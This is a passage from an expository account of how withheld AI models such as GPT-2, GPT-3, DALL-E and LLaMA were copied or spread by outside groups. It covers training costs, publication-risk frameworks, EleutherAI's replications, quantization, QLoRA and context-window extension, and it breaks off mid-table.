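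Leahy had the same paper as the Brown students and at least as much hardware as OpenAI. His result was worse, most likely because he settled many details of the training himself, whereas the students took theirs from people who had already trained a large model. Their datasets also differed, and nobody ran the experiment that would separate the causes. Other attempts may have failed in private. Solaiman and her co-authors wrote that OpenAI had been largely unable to find out how replication efforts were going.

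Both copies of GPT-2 are therefore evidence of what happens when a laboratory publishes a method but withholds the trained model. They don't show whether a small team could have found the method. OpenAI concluded only that withholding the larger versions would not stop a motivated group from rebuilding them, since it had already described GPT-2 and released smaller versions.

OpenAI withheld its training code, but the Grover team, a university group with a similar model, shared its own. This probably helped the Brown students more than any skill they brought to the project. If the Grover team had also withheld its code, the students might have ended up with a model like Leahy's.

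### Who gains from publication

The dispute over GPT-2 prompted Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, to ask in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. They noticed that both sides had borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI spoke of "responsible disclosure", the practice of warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Gokaslan told them in an interview that the wait between the warning and the public announcement is often only about a month, and that a delay of several months was therefore too long.

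"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists two factors that determine how much a publication helps an attacker. The first is counterfactual possession, meaning whether the attacker would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or getting it from another attacker. The second is absorption capacity, meaning whether the attacker can understand the publication and has the money and skills to act on it.

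The same two factors apply to defenders, but defenders also need a solution. Publication helps them more when it brings many people to work on the problem, and when an effective defence exists and is easy to distribute. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. A programmer can often fix a flaw within weeks, and automatic updates then carry the fix to millions of machines.

Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that AI misuse would be as easy to fix as flaws in computer security, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which no software update can change. Detection software also has limits. When Grover's makers filtered its fake articles through their own detector, the ones that got through were harder to catch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively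 concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

They had two replies to the argument that anyone could rebuild GPT-2. First, a state might manage it but weaker groups might not, and the effect on all potential wrongdoers matters. Second, many people who can rebuild a model from a paper could not have come up with the idea behind it. They completely rejected the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and wanted researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to adopt.

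That test is reasonable for a researcher deciding how to behave, but it cannot be used to predict how long a secret will last. How long a small developer waits for a model depends on what other groups do, and in 2019 at least one group was willing to publish.

Shevlane and Dafoe also described a "Goldilocks zone" of people who gain the most from a publication because they can use the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. Each part of a result has its own zone. A scientific insight helps strong researchers who had nearly reached it, code helps less skilled people, and weights help those who cannot pay for training. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about attackers, but the same reasoning applies to honest developers. A large laboratory that wanted GPT-2 in 2019 could train its own, so the people who lost most from the missing weights were individuals and small firms that could not afford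 the $50,000 to do so.

OpenAI expected much the same pattern among malicious users. Solaiman and her co-authors thought the staged release would mainly affect those with low or middling resources. Withholding weights to hold back spammers with few resources would probably also hold back inventors with few resources. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left benefits such as scientific progress and economic growth out of their framework, so a finding that publication harms security would not settle whether to publish.

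### The falling cost of a copy

Andrej Karpathy has retrained GPT-2 several times to show how cheap it has become to train. He estimates that OpenAI's original run used 32 TPUs for a week and cost about $43,000, or $8 per chip-hour. In July 2024 he trained a full-size version in 24 hours on eight rented Nvidia H100 chips. The machine cost $28 an hour, for a total of $672, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. The summary in Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024) includes his caveats that the program was not perfectly tuned and that he had not tested the model comprehensively.

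Willison reported that Karpathy's nanochat at first needed about 12 hours on the same kind of machine to slightly outperform GPT-2. By the end of January 2026, it needed three hours. Nanochat's models differ from GPT-2 in design, so these runs match its ability without reproducing the model. The January comparison uses the CORE score, an average of 22 tests, on which nanochat reached 0.2585 and GPT-2 0.2565.

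| Date of training | Hardware | Time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (OpenAI) | 32 TPUs | 7 days | $43,000 |
| July 2024 (Karpathy) | 8 H100s | 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 (Karpathy) | 8 H100s | 12 hours | $290 |
| January 2026 (Karpathy) | 8 H100s | 3 hours | $73 |

Willison gave a much lower figure of $20 in 2024 for a "GPT-2 class" model, but it may not apply to the versions OpenAI withheld. The figure matches the cost of a run that Karpathy (2024) described in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*. That run produced the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI never withheld.

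From 2019 to January 2026, the cost of training GPT-2 fell about 600-fold, or by a factor of 2.5 each year. Better chips account for part of the early drop. Between July 2024 and January 2026, the machine stayed the same and its hourly price barely changed, so nearly all of the ninefold saving came from better software, data and training methods. gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* lists several of these improvements, including Muon, a newer procedure for adjusting the model's weights that Karpathy spent a day trying to do without. By 5 February, training time had fallen further, to 2.76 hours, according to a leaderboard on Mintlify.

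These savings came too late to help anyone OpenAI's decision had shut out. By July 2024 the original weights had been free to download for more than four and a half years, so nobody needed to spend $672 to use GPT-2. People now train such models mainly to learn how training works. Karpathy compared GPT-2 to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that beginners practise on. In 2019 the same model could have been the basis of a new product, and a developer who had it in February would have had a nine-month head start over one who waited for the download.

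The newest models had meanwhile become far too expensive for small developers to train. Tom's Hardware compared Karpathy's $672 with a cost of $100 million for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. If that cost also fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, it would take about ten years to reach $10,000. The real rate could be quite different, since GPT-2 is small enough to train on a single machine and thousands of people have practised on it using the paper, the weights and an open copy of the data.

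## GPT-3: method published, model withheld, 2020–2022

In May 2020 OpenAI published a detailed paper about a new language model, GPT-3, but did not let anyone download the model. Volunteers who gathered on a chat server that July set out to build a free copy. By February 2022 they had released a capable model about a ninth the size of GPT-3. Three months later Meta, a far richer organisation, shared a model that roughly matched GPT-3.

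### What OpenAI published

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, its design is nearly the same as GPT-2's, and the discovery was what a model of that size could do. A user could put worked examples, typically 10 to 100, before a question, and GPT-3 would pick up the task from them without further training. On LAMBADA, the test of guessing a passage's last word, it got 76% right without examples and 86% with them. The previous record was 68%.

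OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, starting at 125 million parameters, and found that larger ones generally gained more from examples in the prompt. On LAMBADA, the smallest version did almost 20% worse with examples. A hobbyist who had tried prompting a small model with examples would have had good reason to abandon the method.

The paper also contains much of the training recipe. For each version it lists the number of layers, their width, the number of tokens per training step and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Every version read 300 billion tokens, so the largest needed:

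6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

Training GPT-3 took about 8,300 times as much compute as training Karpathy's nanochat. It was expensive even for OpenAI, which judged that it could not afford to train the model again after a bug left some test questions in the training data.

OpenAI withheld the training code, the data and the weights of all eight versions of GPT-3, but customers could use the model through an API. Outsiders knew the data mixture only in outline. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supplied 60% of the text, and an expanded version of GPT-2's dataset supplied 22%. Two more sources appear only as "Books1" and "Books2", described too briefly for anyone to assemble the same books.

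### EleutherAI

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat service. The Decoder's *GPT-3 alternative* names its founders as Leo Gao, Sid Black and Connor Leahy, who had tried to copy GPT-2 as a student. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, recall that the first goal was a public replication of GPT-3. Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields. Anyone could read the discussions and offer to help without applying. The drawbacks were that volunteers lost interest or delivered late, and that a richer group could take an idea from the public channels and publish it first.

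The volunteers needed text to replace what OpenAI had withheld, so they assembled The Pile without funding. It contained 825 gigabytes from 22 sources, including academic papers, patents, program code, film subtitles and a follow-up to the dataset that two Brown University students had made while copying GPT-2. Meta soon used part of it to train its answer to GPT-3, and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs privately confirmed to EleutherAI that it had trained its own large model on The Pile.

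In 2021 the group released GPT-Neo, in versions with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and then GPT-J, with 6 billion. Phang and colleagues write that each was the largest public English model of its type when it appeared, except for an 11-billion-parameter model that performed badly. Google's free TPU programme, which had also helped the students who copied GPT-2, could not supply enough computing for a model the size of GPT-3. CoreWeave, which was just starting to rent out graphics chips, then offered its machines for free because it wanted someone to test them and hoped to learn what training a large language model requires.

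A worldwide shortage delayed the chips. EleutherAI (2022) described a "year-long odyssey" of shipping delays, technical trouble and debugging before it could announce the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX-20B that February. It held back the free download for seven days as thanks to its donors.

*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes how EleutherAI trained a 20-billion-parameter model on 96 Nvidia A100 chips. The group could not afford to search for good settings at that size, so it started from GPT-3's. OpenAI had listed a learning rate of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ for its 13-billion-parameter version and 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ for the largest. EleutherAI chose a value in between, 0.97 × 10⁻⁴, and copied the number of tokens per step from the largest version. It built on two free programs, Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, and replaced GPT-3's method of encoding each token's position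 with one from a 2021 paper by Jianlin Su and colleagues.

Black and colleagues trained GPT-NeoX-20B with settings borrowed from GPT-3, although the two models differed in design and data. They thought these settings were almost certainly not the best ones. They also noticed a programming error too late to restart training, but small tests suggested that it did no harm.

| Model | Average on seven language tests | Average on factual multiple-choice questions |
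|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, mid-sized version (outsiders estimate 6.7 billion parameters) | 48.6% | 27.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 49.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-3, largest version | 54.0% | 33.4% |

Each factual question has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. The new model scored closer to OpenAI's mid-sized version than to its largest, according to these figures, which EleutherAI published with the announcement.

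API access didn't fully make up for the missing weights and data. EleutherAI could not afford to run GPT-3 through the API on tests that include five examples, and had to reuse another team's published scores. Its own models were better at arithmetic than comparable GPT-3 versions. Black and colleagues suspected that equations in The Pile were the reason, but could not check how often the same sums appeared in GPT-3's training text.

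### A study of nine models

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* is a detailed attempt to measure how fast models like GPT-3 spread and what slowed them. Ben Cottier, then a fellow at this research organisation, spent about 500 hours on it in 2022. He studied nine models, including GPT-3, and interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts, 17 of whom had worked on large language models. For most of his estimates he gave a 90% interval, a range he thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. These ranges are often very wide because much of the evidence rested on his own judgement.

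Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was trained to predict text, took at least 10²³ operations to train, and used all its parameters on every token. Seven of the nine models qualified. He set a stricter standard for replication, which required the developer to train the same design from scratch and come within 2% of the original's performance on the same tests.

| Event | Date | Time since GPT-3's paper |
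|---|---|---|
| DeepMind finishes Gopher, a better model, and keeps it private | December 2020 | 7 months |
| AI21 Labs finishes a similar model and offers it through an API | About June 2021 | About a year |
| EleutherAI releases GPT-NeoX-20B, a weaker model | February 2022 | 20 months |
| Meta shares OPT-175B, which is about as good | May 2022 | 23 months |
| The BigScience project releases BLOOM, a similar model | July 2022 | About 26 months |

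DeepMind therefore had a comparable model much sooner than people who needed to download one. Cottier was 85% confident that, in the two years after GPT-3's publication, no academic group, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had built a publicly known GPT-3-like model alone. Each publicly known model came from a company that worked on machine learning and had more than $10 million, or from a partnership with such a company. AI21 Labs, a start-up that built its model alone, had reportedly raised $34.5 million.

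This finding depends somewhat on the threshold he chose. He estimated that GPT-NeoX-20B took 9.3 × 10²² operations to train, only 7% short of that threshold. A slightly lower one would have included this model, which volunteers built on donated chips. But the model was clearly worse than GPT-3, so the finding still holds for anyone who wanted GPT-3's abilities.

Cottier also compared the cost of GPT-3 with that of OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to copy it.

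| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including tests and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The final training run became about seven times cheaper in two years, mostly because of better chips. Meta used A100s, which can be up to six times as efficient for this work as the V100s OpenAI had used. In a later comment, Cottier added that Meta had reported getting 47% of its chips' theoretical speed, against 21% for GPT-3, though he was unsure whether developers measured this the same way.

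A larger budget could make up for some lack of skill. He estimated that copying GPT-3 by 2022 with a total computing budget of $2 million would have taken talent and hardware that only three to seven laboratories had. With $10 million, four people with two years' experience between them could have done it, because they could have afforded to waste more chip time and fail more often.

### OPT-175B and BLOOM

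Meta published OPT-175B's training code and let researchers apply for the weights. Rethink Priorities estimated that hundreds to thousands of people working in universities, government and industry could get them. A hobbyist without such a job would probably have had to wait for BLOOM.

OPT-175B barely qualified as a replication of GPT-3. It was about 2% less accurate on average across the 14 tests that both developers reported. After a reader objected, Cottier wrote that he would probably no longer class it as a success. By that stricter standard, outsiders waited at least 23 months for an equally good model.

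BLOOM came from BigScience, an open collaboration of academic, industrial and independent researchers. Two French research agencies provided about €3 million of computing on a public supercomputer, and anyone could download the model. Hugging Face, a company with at least $40 million in funding, had started the project and seems to have done most of the development. BLOOM shows that people without money of their own could help build a model of this size, provided that a government paid for the computing and a company supplied experienced engineers.

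Once the weights were public, using them was cheap. Cottier estimated that running BLOOM on rented chips for a day would cost $240 and produce 150 million English words. The same amount of text from GPT-3's API would have cost $4,000. He thought a very good computer science graduate who had taken a course on language models could set this up within three months. The $240 price is only good value if the user keeps the machine busy all day, so someone with only occasional questions would still have paid less with an API.

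### What the missing parts cost EleutherAI

Cottier estimated how much each of OpenAI's publication decisions had affected GPT-NeoX-20B.

| Part of GPT-3 | OpenAI's decision | Estimated effect on EleutherAI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Withheld | Two months lost | 1–6 months |
| Data, and code to prepare it | Withheld | Four weeks lost | 1–10 weeks |
| Settings | Published | Two weeks saved | 0–6 weeks |

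The figure for code assumes that no comparable program was available from anyone else either. For settings, he also gave a higher estimate of one month, with a range of zero to three. He inferred all these figures from the project's records and from talking to the people involved, not from an experiment.

Work on the training program began in December 2020, 14 months before the release, and two months is about a seventh of that. The data added another month, but EleutherAI had finished The Pile by about the time this work began, so most of that delay probably came earlier. Contributors spent much of the remaining time waiting for chips and getting the software to run on them. Most worked on the project far less than full time, so a paid team would have lost fewer weeks.

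Calculated the same way, Meta's delay from the lack of published code was only two weeks. But its whole project took about 11 weeks, so it lost a similar share of its time, 18% compared with EleutherAI's 14%. EleutherAI's volunteers had a longer delay partly because all of their work took longer.

Copying settings also saves the cost of trial runs. Cottier estimated this saving at 8% of the total computing cost of replicating a model like GPT-3, with a range of 1% to 20%. A group without a donor would still have had to pay the rest.

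GPT-NeoX-20B's own computing needs follow from the figures in its paper. Training took 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens, or 473 billion tokens in all:

6 × 20 billion parameters × 473 billion tokens ≈ 5.7 × 10²² operations

This is 18% of GPT-3's total. Cottier's higher estimate of 9.3 × 10²² would make it 30%. Part of the difference may be because EleutherAI's program repeated some calculations to save memory, which the formula does not count.

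Black and colleagues report that each chip sustained 117 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 96 chips would need about 58 days for the lower figure and 96 days for the higher one. Google charged about $2.93 an hour for such a chip in 2022, so the run would have cost roughly $400,000 to $650,000 at list price. Earlier tests used about half as much computing again. EleutherAI paid none of this, but without CoreWeave it would have needed to raise most of a million dollars. By contrast, the group made up for the missing code and data with about three months of unpaid work.

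### Was computing power the main barrier?

Cottier concluded that the main obstacle to producing models like GPT-3 was getting enough compute, followed by expertise. He estimated that compute for a typical project cost 16 times as much as salaries (3 to 81 times) and 31 times as much as data collection (7 to 97 times). Black told him that EleutherAI had also been limited more by compute than by talent, and Stella Biderman, the project's lead scientist, said they could not afford to do as much testing as they should have.

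Hardware limited the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, but so did EleutherAI's choice about how long to spend on one model. The 96 chips that trained it, running at the same speed, could have carried out the 3.15 × 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3 in about 325 days. In practice it would have taken longer, because a larger model is harder to divide among chips and its training is more likely to fail partway. CoreWeave would also have had to give up a valuable set of machines for a year.

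EleutherAI could have used the same chips better if it had known something that DeepMind published in March 2022, a month after GPT-NeoX-20B came out. DeepMind had trained many models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. (Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better.) With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, the formula is:

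loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model size and unlimited training text. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it is trained on more text. For GPT-3, the second term is 0.06 and the third is 0.25, so the model was very large for the amount of text it was trained on. A developer could get the same loss with less compute by training a much smaller model on more text.

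| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 2.00 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 473 billion | 5.7 × 10²² | 2.04 |
| Cheapest match for GPT-3 | 15 billion | 1.17 trillion | 1.05 × 10²³ | 2.00 |

Cottier calculated the figures in the last row. Training that model would take a third of GPT-3's compute, which EleutherAI's chips could have supplied in about 108 days. The group would also have needed more text, since it had already made slightly more than one pass through The Pile. Cottier thought that by the end of 2022 a group like EleutherAI could match GPT-3 if it collected enough text.

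The prediction is rough because DeepMind fitted the formula to its own models and text, and two models with the same loss can perform quite differently on a particular test. It has some practical support, as Amazon trained a 20-billion-parameter model on about that much text and beat GPT-3 on some tests.

If the calculation is approximately right, the finding was, in Tom Brown's terms, a compute multiplier of about three. DeepMind kept its best models private, but by disclosing this finding it cut the price of a GPT-3 equivalent to about a third for everyone. Cottier, who favoured more secrecy because he worried about the risks of advanced AI, ranked such insights as the most harmful thing a laboratory could publish, ahead of data, models and code.

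### Publicity and delay

DeepMind and Google had no GPT-3 of their own in May 2020, although both had the chips, engineers and data to build one. According to Cottier, they weren't convinced that such a large model would be worth the money. He estimated that knowing about GPT-3 sped up each company's work by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher who worked on Gopher, told him that the company had already begun to build larger language models but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

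Rethink Priorities ranked publicity about GPT-3 first among the things that sped up other developers, followed by donated computing and then free software for training large models. The excitement came more from API examples that people posted on Twitter than from the paper. Selling access to GPT-3 could therefore lead rivals to build their own models even though OpenAI withheld the weights.

Publicity also helped small developers, although they were less able than large labs to act on it. EleutherAI existed because its founders had heard about GPT-3 and wanted a free version. Knowing that the model worked gave them a goal and probably made it easier to attract volunteers and a donor. They still took more than a year and a half to produce a model, which was weaker than GPT-3, while DeepMind surpassed GPT-3 in seven months.

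Laboratories can also delay publishing a result. Cottier judged that OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind delayed its Gopher paper by nine months. Both laboratories seemed to want, among other things, to delay wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thought the delays had probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, but he did not estimate by how much.

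The lengths of these delays are uncertain because writing a paper takes time. Even Meta, which wanted to share OPT-175B, published four months after training ended. The evidence that OpenAI waited on purpose is better. In an interview for Toby Shevlane's research on publication, a senior member of the company said that GPT-3 had existed for a long time before the paper and that "we delayed the paper". The wait was tense because a rival might have published first.

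A late announcement may have delayed EleutherAI more than the missing code did. The group could not start copying GPT-3 before it knew the model existed, so announcing it four months late could have set the group back by up to four months, twice Cottier's estimate for the missing code. The loss would have been smaller if the volunteers would have spent those months waiting for chips anyway.

Cottier also guessed that if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor its earlier paper on how performance improves with scale, another organisation would have made an equivalent discovery in about six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. Small developers would also have had to wait for that organisation to publish. DeepMind, for example, announced Gopher a year after finishing it.

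## Image generators and released language models, 2021–2023

On the same day in January 2021, OpenAI announced DALL-E, which generated pictures from written descriptions, and CLIP, which scores how well a picture fits a piece of text. OpenAI withheld DALL-E but put a version of CLIP online with its weights. CLIP can't generate pictures by itself, but within weeks hobbyists were using its scores to make pictures of their own.

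### Steering an image generator with CLIP

OpenAI trained CLIP on hundreds of millions of images with captions. CLIP turns a picture into one list of numbers and a text into another, and the two lists are similar when the text describes the picture. CLIP does not generate images, but according to ML Berkeley's *Alien Dreams*, it took people only a day to notice that it could guide programs that do. Ryan Murdock, an artist and machine learning researcher, was one of those people.

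Other researchers had already published several image generators. A generator turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture, but nobody knows in advance which code will produce "a sunset". Murdock used CLIP to search for it. A couple of weeks after CLIP's release he published The Big Sleep, which steered a generator called BigGAN. Around April, he and Katherine Crowson began using VQGAN, a newer generator from Heidelberg University. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, describe the procedure:

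1. The program starts from random noise, or from a photograph that the user wants to edit, and expresses it as a VQGAN code.
2. VQGAN turns the code into a picture. The program makes many copies and crops, flips, tilts or recolours each one at random, because the score for a single copy is erratic.
3. CLIP converts the copies and the user's text into numbers. The average distance between them is the loss.
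4. The program works backwards through CLIP and VQGAN to find how a small change to each number in the code would affect the loss. It then shifts the code in the direction that reduces the loss, leaving the weights of both networks alone.
5. It repeats the process from step 2, 400 times in Crowson's experiments.

The full loss has a second term:

loss = CLIP distance + α × average of the squared numbers in the code

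Here α sets how much the second term counts. It pulls the code towards zero, which reduced patches of unwanted texture.

Backpropagating through CLIP requires its weights. With an API that returned only a score, a user could see how well a picture matched the prompt, but not how to improve it. They would have to change the numbers encoding the picture one at a time and pay for a query after each change.

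Murdock and Crowson probably had the idea independently. Crowson's paper credits her with it, but acknowledges that Murdock developed a very similar technique at the same time, did not release it, and declined an invitation to be a co-author. Stochastic Labs, an artists' residency, credits Murdock instead in its profile *Ryan Murdock (Advadnoun)*. Both had access to the same two released models, which is the usual condition for multiple discovery.

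The method spread through public notebooks, web pages where visitors could type a prompt and run the code on Google's computers. Crowson's group kept memory use below 11 gigabytes so the program would fit on an Nvidia K80, the largest chip that free accounts could easily get. The group measured nearly 16 minutes per picture on a K80 and about three on a V100. CoreWeave, which also donated the chips for GPT-NeoX-20B, supplied computing for many of the experiments and for a free demonstration on EleutherAI's chat server. A user of that server discovered that adding "rendered in unreal engine", a reference to a video game engine, to a prompt made the pictures look more realistic.

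The method avoided training in exchange for slower generation. minDALL-E, a small copy of DALL-E, generated a picture in 16 seconds on a V100 but had taken 792 chip-hours to train. Crowson and colleagues estimated that its faster generation would make up for the training time only after about 15,800 pictures, far more than most hobbyists would make.

They also asked people to rate how well pictures matched 12 prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their method averaged 4.6, minDALL-E 2.7, and the higher-scoring version of GLIDE, another OpenAI generator, 3.3. This does not show that their method was better than OpenAI's best generators, because they chose the prompts themselves and OpenAI had released only a reduced version of GLIDE. OpenAI's researchers refused them access to the full version and to DALL-E. ML Berkeley judged the CLIP pictures less precise than the examples OpenAI had shown from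 DALL-E. Even so, by 2022 more than a dozen commercial apps offered the method, and people had used it over 10 million times on a handful of websites.

### DALL-E mini and Stable Diffusion

In July 2021, machine learning engineer Boris Dayma led a small team that tried to copy DALL-E at a community event organised by Hugging Face and Google. Their model, DALL-E mini, was about 27 times smaller than the original and trained for three days on one TPU machine, which Google lent for free. (The similarly named minDALL-E is a separate model from the Korean company Kakao Brain.) The team reused VQGAN to convert between pictures and tokens, and CLIP to choose the best results. The model's pictures were crude, but they became a craze on social media in mid-2022, while many people were still waiting for access to OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

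Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, was much better and much more expensive. It starts with random noise in a compressed representation of an image and removes the noise in small steps, guided by the prompt. Researchers in Munich, several of whom had made VQGAN, developed the method with the start-up Runway. Another start-up, Stability AI, paid for the computing, which its founder said cost about $600,000 for 150,000 hours on A100 chips. The first version used part of CLIP to process prompts, so OpenAI's release of CLIP contributed to a free competitor to its own image generator.

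Nobody working alone could have paid for that training run. But once the weights were public, thousands of people ran the model on gaming graphics cards and adapted it to particular styles.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It published the method and some of the code but gave the weights only to approved researchers. The weights leaked on 3 March, according to a timeline in an internal Google memo published in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023).

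LLaMA was worth copying because Meta had trained fairly small models on a great deal of text, as DeepMind had recommended in 2022. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests. A model of that size could run on a good home computer, whereas GPT-3 would have been too large even if OpenAI had released it.

The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights helped individuals more than small companies. Meta's licence prohibited commercial use. A hobbyist could ignore this with little risk, but a start-up would have struggled to attract investors for a product built on leaked weights. Those companies had to wait until July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial uses.

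### llama.cpp: storing weights in fewer bits

Language models usually store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so LLaMA's smallest version takes up 14 gigabytes. Georgi Gerganov, a programmer working on his own, wrote llama.cpp, a program that runs the model with 4 bits per weight and without a graphics card. Within about two weeks of the leak, llama.cpp was producing text at a practical speed on a MacBook.

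Storing numbers with fewer bits is known as quantization. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so a program can't simply cut off the end of each number. In a common method, it divides the weights into small blocks and finds the largest weight in each block, ignoring signs. It then stores a scale for the block and a whole number for each weight:

stored number = round(weight ÷ scale), where scale = largest weight ÷ 7

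Suppose a block contains the weights 0.70, −0.22 and 0.09. The scale is 0.1, so the program stores 7, −2 and 1. To recover the weights, it multiplies by the scale and gets 0.70, −0.20 and 0.10. The small errors do limited harm because each of the model's calculations adds up thousands of such numbers. Each block has its own scale because one unusually large weight would otherwise enlarge the scale for the whole model, and most of the other weights would round to zero.

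At 4 bits per weight, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model shrinks to about 3.5 gigabytes, plus the scaling factors stored with the weights. It also runs faster, because the computer has to read every weight from memory for each token and smaller weights mean less data to read. Very cheap machines were still limited by their memory. Artem Andreenko got LLaMA working on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobby computer, but the computer had to keep moving weights in and out of memory, which made it too slow to be useful.

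### QLoRA: fine-tuning on one card

Running a model takes much less memory than fine-tuning it. For each weight, ordinary fine-tuning stores the weight itself (2 bytes), the direction in which to adjust it, called the gradient (2 bytes), and two running averages that the Adam method uses to decide the size of the adjustment (8 bytes). For LLaMA's largest version, that comes to:

65 billion × 12 bytes = 780 gigabytes

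Fine-tuning a language model with 65 billion parameters ordinarily took more than 780 gigabytes of memory, about as much as ten large data-centre chips hold. In May 2023, *QLoRA*, by Dettmers, Pagnoni and two colleagues at the University of Washington, presented a method that reduced this to less than 48 gigabytes, the memory of a single professional card.

Part of the saving came from LoRA, a method that Microsoft researchers had published in 2021. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains two thin grids of numbers, L₁ and L₂, beside each large grid W:

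output = input × W + s × input × L₁ × L₂

The constant s sets the strength of the correction. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million weights. If L₁ has 64 columns and L₂ has 64 rows, together they contain about 1 million. Only these small grids, called adapters, need gradients and running averages.

Dettmers and colleagues also compressed the frozen weights to 4 bits, which earlier methods could not do without training breaking down. They converted the weights back to 16 bits only for calculations. Because weights cluster around zero, the researchers spaced the 16 values available in 4 bits unevenly, so that about the same number of weights fell on each. One 32-bit scale for every 64 weights would occupy about 4 gigabytes, so they compressed the scales too, which saved 3 gigabytes.

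| Memory for LLaMA 65B | Ordinary fine-tuning | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 130 GB | 32.5 GB |
| Scales | None | 1 GB |
| Gradients | 130 GB | For adapters only |
| Running averages | 520 GB | For adapters only |
| Total | 780 GB | Under 48 GB |

The remaining memory, about 14 gigabytes, had to hold the adapters and the intermediate results of the calculation. The group fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter model in 24 hours on one card, and a 33-billion-parameter model in under 12 hours on a consumer card. They then trained more than 1,000 models to study the method, which few university groups could have done without it. Answer.AI's later software for fine-tuning on two gaming cards uses the same technique.

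Dettmers and colleagues reported no loss of quality, but their direct comparisons with full fine-tuning used much smaller models, mostly with 3 billion parameters or fewer. Compressing models below 4 bits is harder. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) improved on earlier methods in *CLoQ* by choosing better starting values for the adapters, with the clearest gains at 2 bits.

### Hobbyists extend the context

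LLaMA's context window, the amount of text it could take into account at once, was about 2,000 tokens. In mid-2023, people posting under pseudonyms found ways to make it several times longer.

LLaMA marks each token's position with RoPE, the rotation method that EleutherAI had also adopted for GPT-NeoX-20B. The model arranges the numbers it compares between tokens into pairs and treats each pair as a point on a circle. It rotates every point by an angle that depends on the token's position:

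angle = position × 10,000^(−2d/D)

D is the total count of these numbers, 128 in LLaMA, and d labels the pair, from 0 for the fastest to 63 for the slowest. When the model compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles matters, and this difference encodes how far apart they are. The fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens. The slowest takes about 54,000, so it covers less than 4% of a turn in a 2,000-token training text. Longer texts rotate it to angles that did not occur in training, and the output degenerates.

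A hobbyist called kaiokendev solved this by scaling down the token positions. Dividing them all by four gives token 8,000 the position of token 2,000, so every angle stays within the range used in training. Researchers at Meta published the same idea at about the same time. The model needs a little fine-tuning to work with the scaled positions, and the scaling also slows the fast-rotating pairs, which help the model tell neighbouring words apart.

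Another user, bloc97, posted a remedy on Reddit that changed only three lines of code. It raises the 10,000 in the formula to a larger number:

new base = 10,000 × s^(D/(D−2))

For a window four times as long, s is 4 and the new base is about 40,900. This slows the slowest pair by a factor of four, leaves the fastest unchanged, and slows the others by intermediate amounts. The method worked fairly well without training, but after fine-tuning it did worse than kaiokendev's. A third user, emozilla, made the scale grow with the length of the text so that the method would not worsen results on short texts.

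Bloc97 and emozilla were Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle, who then wrote up the work with colleagues from EleutherAI and the University of Geneva. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) describes their version, which sets each pair's speed according to how many times it turns within the original window. Pairs that turn more than 32 times keep their speed, those that don't complete one turn slow down by the full factor, and the rest get a blend of the two. The method also slightly sharpens the model's choice of which tokens to attend to. *YaRN* later appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

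Peng and colleagues compared the chip time needed to extend models with 7 billion parameters. The costs below use the 2022 list price of $2.93 an hour.

| Model and method | Context window | A100-hours | Approximate cost |
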